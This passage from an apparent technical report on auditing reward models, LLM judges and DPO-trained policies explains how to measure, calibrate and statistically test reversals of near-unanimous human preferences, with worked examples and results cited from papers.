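With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt, 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 526 independent pairs, and the interval widens to 4.3% to 8.4%. The effect can be much larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading benchmark was three times larger after accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage.

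The auditor can also use a cluster bootstrap, which draws random samples of whole prompts, with all their pairs, and recalculates the rate each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that includes this method.

### Comparing two models

Two models should be compared on the same pairs, because the difference between them can be real even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose model A reverses 60 pairs and model B reverses 40, with intervals of 4.7% to 7.6% and 3.0% to 5.4%. If both models reverse the same 30 pairs, then A alone reverses 30 more and B alone reverses 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 pairs would be equally likely to be reversed by A or by B. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a probability of only about 0.2% for a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, so the difference is probably real.

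Wrong labels matter less here because both models are scored against the same labels. If the label errors are independent of both models, correcting for them only changes the difference between their reversal rates from 2 to 2.1 percentage points.

### Matching deployment traffic

The overall rate also depends on how many pairs of each type the auditor collected. Malik and colleagues average the six domains of RewardBench 2 equally, although one has 102 prompts and another 495. Equal weighting is reasonable for a benchmark of separate skills, but an audit of a deployed system should weight each category by how often it comes up in use. In this invented example, medical questions make up a fifth of the consensus set but a twentieth of the relevant traffic.

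| Category | Consensus pairs | Reversals | Reversal rate | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 70% |
| Coding | 400 | 22 | 5.5% | 25% |
| Medical questions | 200 | 28 | 14% | 5% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 100% |

Weighting by traffic reduces the rate from 6% to 3.8%, with an interval of about 2.6% to 5.1%. Each category's weight should be its share of the traffic on which people would agree, not of all traffic. If people agree about coding answers more often than about general ones, coding should get a larger weight than its share of prompts. The medical rate should also be reported separately, because a low average can hide a serious problem in a small category.

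### Searching many categories

An auditor who checks enough categories will find one that looks bad by chance. With 20 independent categories and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag subgroups, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th is at most $0.05k/20$, and flags the first $k$ categories. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest are above 0.05, Holm's method flags one category and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.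 Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for deciding which categories to examine next.

Neither method accounts for categories that the auditor thought of after seeing the reversals. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) says that proposing categories and validating them must be kept separate when the proposals draw on the results. The auditor could look for patterns in half the prompts and test them on the other half.

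### Naming individual reversals

An auditor can estimate the rate well without knowing which pairs are real reversals. If the independence assumption holds, about 19 of the 60 apparent reversals in the worked audit are label errors, so about a third of the entries in a published list of all 60 would be wrong.

Each pair on such a list needs new votes, without counting the original ones, because wrongly labeled pairs are more likely to be on the list. Even if the auditor requires a vote of 29 to 0, about three out of 60 pairs with exactly 90% agreement would pass by chance. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the pairs, as with the categories, limits the share of these mistakes on the list.

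If the labels hold up, the auditor can attribute the reversal to the model tested. Attributing it to the training data or method requires more evidence, because another training run might not produce the same reversal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five random seeds and found that its ability to resolve subtle preferences depended heavily on the seed. Changing only the seed of the final training stage may understate the variation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models disagreed more on unfamiliar data when their underlying language models had also been trained with different seeds.

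Retrained models should be compared by their margins, not their raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which is a standard deviation of about two points. Some of that variance may come from one model scoring everything higher than another, which doesn't affect the rankings.

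Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared margins across ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the average margin favored the response that people had rejected. On one pair, it was −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75. But many of these labels may have been wrong. When GPT-4 relabeled the validation data, it agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. These weren't consensus pairs, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases. Still, a reversal that appears in every retrained model could mean the label is wrong, so the pair still needs new votes.

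An auditor who can't retrain the model but has its weights can score each pair many times with random parts of the network switched off. Viswanathan and colleagues use this technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, to estimate how uncertain a score is. It can show which rankings are fragile, but not what a new training run would produce.

### How severe the reversals are

Two models could each reverse 60 pairs, one by tiny margins and the other by large ones. The size of the margins matters when developers train a policy on the scores. The table uses the formula for ideal training from the first section, with the same penalty weight of 0.1.

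| Margin in favor of the rejected response | Predicted preference for it | Training multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 148 |
| 1 | 73% | about 22,000 |

The auditor should report how the margins on the reversed pairs are distributed, for example with a histogram or by giving the median and the largest values. To compare models with different score scales, the auditor can divide each margin by the typical spread of that model's scores for responses to the same prompt.

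How the rejected response scores relative to the policy's other responses also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes two ways a bad response with too high a score can do harm. If it outscores the best response, training can push the policy toward it. If it only scores above the policy's current average, training can stall near it for a while. A reversal between two responses that both score far below average matters less, because the policy will learn to avoid both.

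A consensus set may miss the reward model's worst errors, because its pairs were fixed before the policy was trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training concentrates on responses whose scores are much too high, even if the reward model is accurate on average. An auditor could repeat the measurement on responses from the trained policy.

### What an audit should report

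At a minimum, an audit report should state:

- who the annotators were, how many judged each pair, and how much agreement a pair needed;
- where the prompts and responses came from, and how the auditor checked that they weren't in the training data;
- the exact version of the model, the chat template, the numerical precision and the tolerance, and for a judge, the full prompt and output format;
- the numbers of pairs, prompts, reversals and ties, and for a judge, the number of verdicts that depended on the order;
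- the observed reversal rate, with an interval that accounts for several pairs sharing a prompt;
- the estimated share of wrong labels, how the auditor estimated it, and the corrected rate;
- the rate in each category, the weights behind any average, and how many categories the auditor tested;
- the distribution of margins on the reversed pairs;
- which of these rules the auditor fixed before seeing the scores.

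## Do reward scores reflect how strongly annotators agree?

Reversals depend only on the sign of the margin, but calibration to agreement concerns its size, which determines the predicted preference. If a model is calibrated, then across the pairs where it predicts a 90% preference for its favored response, about 90% of people should prefer that response.

This definition concerns averages, so a calibrated model can still make large errors on individual pairs. Suppose people agree unanimously on half the pairs in a dataset and split evenly on the other half. A model favors the right response on every unanimous pair, but predicts a 75% preference for its favored response on all pairs. The model is calibrated because people prefer its favored response 75% of the time overall, but each prediction is off by 25 percentage points.

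*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires the model's prediction for each pair of responses to match the fraction of people who prefer each one. A model that is calibrated only on average can reverse many unanimous preferences, but a model that met this standard exactly could not reverse any, because it would have to predict 100% for the response that everyone prefers.

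### Drawing the reliability curve

An auditor can check average calibration with a reliability curve:

1. For each pair, compute the predicted preference for the response that the model scored higher. This number is never below 50%.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by prediction, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
3. In each bin, average the predictions and average the vote shares of the favored responses.
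4. Plot the second average against the first.

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

If the auditor bins pairs by the model's prediction, small panels make the points noisier but don't bias them. Binning by vote share does bias them. In the half-and-half dataset from the earlier sections, an ideal model predicts 95% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest. Its predictions average only 85% on the pairs where three annotators were unanimous, because three annotators sometimes agree by chance on the 50% pairs. The vote share on the unanimous pairs is 100%, so the ideal model looks underconfident.

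The votes in a bin aren't independent either. With 100 pairs and five votes on each, the average vote share is accurate to within about 3 points if every vote has a 90% chance of going to the favored response. If 90 of the pairs are unanimous for the favored response and 10 are unanimous against it, the average is accurate only to within about 6 points. Resampling whole prompts, as for the reversal rate, accounts for the error in both cases.

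Ties need a separate rule. If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, a pair that every annotator called a tie has the same 50% vote share as a pair on which annotators had firm preferences but split evenly. For MultiPref, Halpern and colleagues excluded annotations that indicated ties.

### Allowing for small panels

The Brier score measures calibration pair by pair. It is the average squared difference between the predicted preference $q$ and the vote share $v$, and lower is better. If a pair's population agreement is $p$ and $n$ people vote on it, the expected value is

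$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-v)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which doesn't depend on the model. Halpern and colleagues prove that it remains even when predictions are perfect. On a 60–40 pair with five votes, it is 0.048. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which covers cyberbullying ratings, likewise points out that when each comment has five labels, even a model that predicted the whole pool's split exactly couldn't match those labels.

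The auditor can estimate the noise from the votes by averaging $v(1-v)/(n-1)$ over the pairs, and then subtract it. This expression equals 0.04 for a 4–1 vote and 0 for a 5–0 vote. The correction needs at least two votes per pair. It is unnecessary when comparing two models on the same votes, since the noise is the same for both.

The noise is largest when each pair has only one vote. In that case, a model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so any model with a higher score does worse than one that always predicts 50%.

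### How a calibrated model can reverse preferences

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the population is unanimous on 500 and splits 60 to 40 on the other 500. Three models all favor the majority's choice on the split pairs.

- Model A favors the right response on every unanimous pair too, and predicts 98% on all 1,000 pairs.
- Model B ranks every pair as A does, but always predicts 80%.
- Model C predicts 60% on the split pairs and 90% on the unanimous ones, but favors the wrong response on 50 of the unanimous ones.

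| Model | Predicted preference | Actual agreement with the favored response | Brier score, without noise | Reversal rate on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 0.072 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0.040 | 0% |
| C | 60% and 90% | 60% and 90% | 0.045 | 10% |

Model C has a perfect reliability curve. Where it predicts 90% agreement, all annotators prefer the response it favors on 450 pairs and the other response on 50, so the average is 90%. Model A never reverses a preference but has the worst reliability curve and the worst Brier score. With five votes per pair, noise would add 0.024 to each Brier score without changing the models' order.

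A low enough Brier score limits how often a model can reverse near-unanimous preferences, though not by much. If at least 90% of people prefer one response and the model gives the other a probability above 50%, the squared error on that pair is at least 0.4², or 0.16. A noise-corrected score of 0.008 therefore means the model reverses such preferences on at most 5% of all pairs. If near-unanimous pairs make up only a quarter of the dataset, the model could still reverse 20% of them.

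It is more informative to plot the consensus set separately, using the predicted preference for the response the panel chose instead of the one the model scored higher. Every prediction below 50% is then a reversal, and the confident reversals are easy to spot near 0%.

### Rescaling the scores

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by the same positive number $T$. This can't change the sign of a margin, so a model has the same number of reversals after recalibration.

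*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this with an LLM judge based on Gemma-2-9B. Temperature scaling reduced the judge's mean squared error against vote shares from 0.116 to 0.084, while its agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. The ten votes on each test pair came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering as a series of randomly chosen personas. The result therefore shows that the error can fall without a change in majority agreement, but it doesn't show how well the judge predicts human votes.

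The value of $T$ also depends on whether the auditor fits it to individual votes or majority labels. Suppose a model favors one response by a margin of 2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%, on many pairs where people split 70 to 30 for that response. Fitting $T$ to individual votes gives 2.36, which lowers the prediction to 70%. Fitting it to majority labels pushes the prediction toward 100%, because the favored response wins the majority label on every pair.

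Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated this problem with a classifier and one group of examples on which annotators split 70–30. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the simulated annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Anyone who checked only the majority labels would have concluded that the scaling worked. Tao, Luo and colleagues also found that, on image and language datasets, fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as fitting to the full distribution of annotations. Recalibration therefore needs far fewer annotations than building a consensus set.

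Recalibration may also provide most of the benefit of retraining. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, recalibrating an overconfident model trained on majority labels recovered most of the advantage of a model trained on the full set of labels. But recalibrating with a single temperature shrinks every margin by the same factor, so it can't help much if a model's margins are as large on pairs that divide people as on pairs where they agree.

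### Confidence on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models have roughly this problem. They used two datasets: MultiPref, labeled by 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2, labeled by about 1,000 crowdworkers from the company Scale AI. For each dataset, they fine-tuned reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example.

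The table gives the average predicted preference for the model's favored response. The Skywork model is the large one from the first section.

| Reward model | Test data | Nobody rejected the majority's choice | Most annotators called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
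| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |

Training on all the labels made the models less confident, whether or not annotators agreed. On MultiPref, it lowered predictions by 12 points where annotators agreed and by 8 points where most saw a tie, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Reward scores for diverging pairs looked more like those for agreed pairs than those for ties. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a regression model to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores that annotators gave each response. With majority labels, the model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

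These numbers don't show which response the models favored. The paper labels its results "chosen" and "rejected", which usually refer to the annotators' choices, but defines them as the reward model's. It also reports accuracy, which does depend on which response the model favored. Skywork's accuracy on MultiPref was 65.1%, but this measures agreement with every annotator's label, including labels on pairs where annotators disagreed, so it doesn't show how often the model reversed a unanimous preference.

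Zhang and colleagues tested whether margins could identify divided pairs by treating a small margin as a sign of disagreement and computing the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the other group. Random guessing gives 0.5. Every ordinary reward model scored between 0.400 and 0.494, so a small margin predicted disagreement slightly worse than chance.

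A small margin is ambiguous because it's the right output both when nobody cares which response wins and when half the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. A single score per response can't distinguish these cases.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. In the version that Zhang and colleagues call Mean-Var, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe how different people might score the response. The difference between two responses' rewards also has a distribution, which Zhang and colleagues divide into bands. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one. Training matches the probability in each band to the share of annotators who gave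 that label.

A pair looks divisive if the averages are close but the spreads are wide, which they measure as

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. Low values indicate likely disagreement. A second version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and looks for responses likely to get both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
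|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean-Var | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-score classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 0.16 matches the rise in AUROC on both MultiPref (0.458 to 0.615) and HelpSteer2 (0.489 to 0.648). The improvement is real, but it starts from a very low base. An AUROC of 0.615 still means picking the wrong pair as the more divisive one 38.5% of the time.

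The spread also has no effect on the ranking. If rewards are normally distributed, the response with the higher average reward has a predicted preference above 50%, whatever the standard deviations. When a model reverses the annotators' preference, a wider spread can bring the predicted preference closer to 50% but can't correct the order.

Comparing spreads between models is also risky. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference data alone can't determine how large the spread should be. They fix the scale by adding labels for whether a response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold.

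With these extra labels, models trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for an ordinary model with averages and spreads. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, one of the new models scored 58.2%, barely above the ordinary model's 57.7%. The extra labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so much of the RewardBench gain could come from those models' quality ratings rather than from better modeling of disagreement.

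### Training on vote shares

A simpler option is to keep one score per response but train on the vote share, often called a soft label. The loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$-v\log\sigma(m) - (1-v)\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the vote share. For a 3–1 vote, that happens at a margin of 1.10. Training on each vote separately gives the same loss, except that pairs with more votes get more weight.

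*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people disagree, the distribution of labels is the correct target. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that classifiers trained on human soft labels matched human uncertainty better than those trained on single labels or machine-generated soft labels. But it cautions that the accuracy gains in earlier studies may have come from better majority labels, because collecting more votes also corrects mistakes.

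For reward models, the best comparison comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label.

| Training data | Labels | Brier score, RewardBench | Brier score, PPE-P | Accuracy, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority | 0.194 | 0.295 | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 0.169 | 0.267 | 60.9% |
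| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 0.178 | 0.285 | 60.3% |

On PPE-P, training on vote shares gave better-calibrated models than training on majority labels, with both MultiPref and HelpSteer3, but three of the four scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. The improvement was smaller with HelpSteer3, perhaps because its cleaning rules had removed many dissenting votes, which made its vote shares similar to majority labels. On RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels did better, because large margins add little error when the ranking is usually right.

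Training on vote shares could reduce or increase reversals, and better Brier scores don't show which. At a margin of zero, a pair's influence on the model is proportional to $v - 0.5$, so a unanimous pair has five times the influence of a 60–40 pair. With majority labels, the two have equal influence. Vote shares should therefore favor unanimous preferences. But in Ge and colleagues' counterexample, training on every vote reversed the unanimous preference, whereas majority labels would have preserved it by reproducing the larger group's ranking.

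Soft labels don't require large panels. Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 simulated votes, with either ten votes for each of 5,000 pairs or one vote for each of 50,000. In the second case, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the probability the judge reports and $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. The average reward is highest when the judge reports the true probability. The Gemma judge trained this way had a squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for the one trained on ten votes per pair. The training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the gap.

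### Several reward models at once

No single Bradley–Terry model can match certain vote shares, such as the three 60–40 splits among a, b and c in the counterexample.

Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem with a weighted group of reward models, called an ensemble. Each member's weight counts toward the response it scores higher, and the ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the total weight behind a response equals the fraction of people who prefer it. Two members are enough for the counterexample. One has the larger group's arrow and 60% of the weight, and the other has the smaller group's arrow and 40%. Together they match every split exactly, and both rank c′ above c, so the ensemble preserves the unanimous preference.

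The arrows for real annotators are unknown. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding an exactly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for one prompt with all the population fractions known. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because the number of members needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each to predict the remaining error and then adjusting the ensemble's weights.

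They tested ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a subset of the TL;DR comparisons and PersonalLLM, whose votes come from AI models. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough for a lower squared error than any single model that outputs only a winner. This is a weak baseline, because on a 75–25 pair a model that can output only "A" or "B" has a squared error of at least 0.0625, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 75% and have no error.

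The weak baseline is also perfect on unanimous pairs, so the ensembles' advantage over it must come entirely from divided pairs. An ensemble could therefore beat this baseline while giving most of its weight to the wrong response on some unanimous pairs.

### LLM judges on unanimous items

LLM judges also have trouble telling disagreement from agreement. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge named a winner on 73.1% of the agreed pairs and 73.8% of the diverging ones. It did so on 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. As with the reward models, these percentages don't measure how often the judge picked the right winner.

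He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compared judges with people at different levels of agreement, an approach they call Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation. In the data they used, three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (short descriptions of code changes), and nine rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. They sorted the items into high, partial and low agreement. For the summaries and messages, "high" meant that everyone gave the same score. Nine raters almost never all give the same score, so for the code, "high" meant that at least five matched the median.

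Within each group, they measured how closely a judge's scores matched the median human score. For comparison, they held out each person in turn and measured how closely that person's scores matched the median of the others. A median is less noisy than one person's scores, so matching it is easier for a judge than matching one another is for people. On contested commit messages, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change had an agreement of 0.63 with the median. People's agreement with one another was only 0.40, but a held-out person's agreement with the others' median was 0.57.

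Selecting contested items creates another bias. An item counts as contested because these raters disagreed about it, which makes them look bad on it, while the judge had no part in the selection. To reduce this bias, He and colleagues split the six raters into two groups of three. They used one group to sort the items and the other to score the judge and the held-out people. This reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.06 to 0.03. The summaries had only three raters, so they instead put a held-out person in the judge's place, and that person appeared to beat the others by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had.

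On unanimous items, the judges' agreement with the human score was well short of perfect. The table gives this agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The original judge was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries and GPT-4 for the commit messages.

| What people rated | Unanimous items | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary's content, Java | 305 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
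| Summary's content, Python | 183 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Message explains what changed | 34 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Message explains why | 85 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The human baseline on these items is exactly 1, but only because the held-out rater's own score counted toward unanimity. When only the other five raters' scores determined which commit messages were unanimous, the held-out rater's agreement dropped to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower, so the selection doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

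An agreement of 0.6 does not imply a reversal rate of 40%, because the judges rated items one at a time and can get ratings wrong while still ranking items correctly. If people give one summary a 5 and another a 3, a judge that gives them a 4 and a 2 gets both scores wrong but the ranking right. The items also came from different pieces of code, so they don't form preference pairs.

The measure itself, Krippendorff's alpha, behaves badly when most scores are the same. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

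$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose people give all 100 messages a 4, and a judge gives 95 of them a 4 and five of them a 3. The judge matches people 95% of the time, but alpha is −0.02, because with so few 3s, chance alone would produce about as much disagreement (0.049) as was observed (0.05). The judge can't reverse any human ranking here, because people gave every message the same score.

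Other chance-corrected measures have the same weakness. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four LLM judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but this category had a lower chance-corrected score than the others. The judges labeled 86% of the answers fully supported, so two judges assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree at least 74% of the time.

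He et al. attribute the very low values in the table's last row to skewed scores, and their second measure supports this. It uses the plain distance between a judge's score and each person's, and gives more weight to items on which people agree. On its scale, 0 is a random scorer and 1 is a typical person. For "why", the three newer models score between 0.75 and 0.80 across all 400 messages. The unanimous messages carry 44% of the weight, so the models could hardly have scored that high if they had rated those messages no better than chance.

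## How can a trained policy be tested for reversals?

A policy writes responses instead of scoring them, so an auditor first has to decide what it means for a policy to rank one response above another. Auditing a reward model can't replace testing the policy. Developers who use Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) have no separate reward model to audit. When there is one, Halpern and colleagues point out that it can satisfy a requirement such as Pareto optimality and still produce a policy that doesn't.

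### Four tests

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole response, which is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred response A and a rejected response B, an auditor can test a policy $\pi$ in four ways:

1. Compare the raw log-probabilities, $\log \pi(A \mid x)$ and $\log \pi(B \mid x)$. The policy reverses the pair if it is more likely to write B.
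2. Divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, then compare.
3. Compare the implicit rewards, which depend on how much training changed each probability.
4. Sample new responses from the policy and ask new annotators to judge them.

The implicit reward of a response $y$ is

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before preference training, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from it. DPO uses these rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores. $\beta$ affects the size of the margin but not its sign, so an auditor can count reversals without knowing $\beta$.

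The first and third tests can give different results for the same pair. In this invented example, summary A has 40 tokens, summary B has 25, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Measure | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −62 | −50 | B |
| Log-probability after training | −59 | −52 | B |
| Log-probability per token after training | −1.48 | −2.08 | A |
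| Implicit reward | 0.3 | −0.2 | A |

Before training, the policy was about 163,000 times as likely to write B as A. After training, it is still about 1,100 times as likely to write B, so the raw test counts a reversal. But because training moved the policy toward A, the implicit reward is 0.5 higher for A, a predicted preference of 62%, and the third test counts a correct ranking. If the reference model had instead strongly favored A and training had only narrowed the gap, the third test would count a reversal and the raw test would not.

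Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the implicit-reward test as a measure of how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. They caution that both responses may still become less likely. In the example, the margin would also be 0.5 if A's log-probability had fallen by 3 and B's by 8, but the policy would then be writing other responses.

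The raw test is closer to what users see, since their responses come from the policy and not from its ratio to an older model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prefer it for this reason, though they don't recommend it as a measure of quality. Its main problem is that a long response tends to lose to a short one, even though people often prefer the longer one, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing the log-probability by length reduces this bias, but the result no longer describes the policy's behavior, because the policy doesn't generate text from length-adjusted probabilities.

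Sampling tests that behavior directly. For the married-man post, an auditor could draw 200 summaries from the policy before preference training and 200 after, mix them, and ask new annotators which ones leave out the separation. If the share rose from 10% to 25%, training would have moved the policy toward something everyone rejected. Sampling is also the only one of the four tests that can be run on a commercial model whose developer doesn't reveal probabilities. But it takes many more human judgments, and the auditor has to work out what people disliked about summary B before counting how often it recurs. Asking annotators to pick between old and new outputs avoids that step, but the new outputs could win overall while repeating this fault more often.

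### What likelihoods have shown since 2024

Chen and colleagues drew attention to the raw test in 2024 by showing how badly preference-trained models did on it. They tested four popular chatbots of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on preference pairs from AlpacaFarm. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Guessing would give 50%. These were ordinary preference pairs, so the results don't show how often the models reversed near-unanimous preferences.

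Perfect training would have done much better. Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction $\alpha$ of people prefer A to B, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 95% agreement and $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $19^{10}$, or about six trillion, which would easily overcome the reference model's bias toward summary B in the table. With 70% agreement, the factor is only about 4,800, which would not be enough. In theory, then, training should correct the reference model's bias most easily when preferences are nearly unanimous.

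Real training stops far short of this. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time it began to overfit. The loss can fall a long way without changing the order of the raw probabilities. For the pair in the table, the loss starts at 0.693 and reaches 0.474 after training, but summary A doesn't become the more likely response until the loss drops below 0.263.

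Later work has shown that DPO can change likelihood rankings substantially, at least on data similar to its training data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) trained three small models on four fifths of RewardBench 2 and tested them on the rest. The share of pairs on which the model favored the chosen response rose by 55% to 77% relative to the untrained model. With training on UltraFeedback instead, the share rose by only about 14% for two of the models and fell by 8% for the third.

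Gopalan and colleagues also proved that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited, error-free data. Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 1 for a, 2 for b and 0 for c. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes a more likely relative to c and b less likely by the same factor. If nearly all the comparisons are between a and c, the best fit puts a's implicit reward 1 above c's. b's implicit reward must then be 1 below c's, so the policy predicts that 88% of people prefer a to b, when 73% prefer b.

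The mechanism also applies to near-unanimous preferences. If b's true reward were 4, 95% of people would prefer it to a, but the fit would hardly change if there were few enough direct comparisons between them. A language model has billions of parameters, so it is much less constrained than the model in this example. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a temporary correction to each training response's reward so that the policy doesn't have to account for the whole mismatch. AuxDPO beat DPO on RewardBench 2 for all three models, with gains of 18% to 43% after training on UltraFeedback.

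A larger network wouldn't remove every mismatch, because no scores, including implicit rewards, can match the three 60–40 splits in Ge and colleagues' counterexample. Wills and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how lopsided preferences can be, such a mismatch sets a minimum on DPO's loss for a network of any size. That minimum comes from disagreement between people, so it doesn't imply that the policy reverses anything they agree on.

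### Rewording and writing

Implicit rewards depend heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same preference pairs. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always agreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary reward models were 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate.

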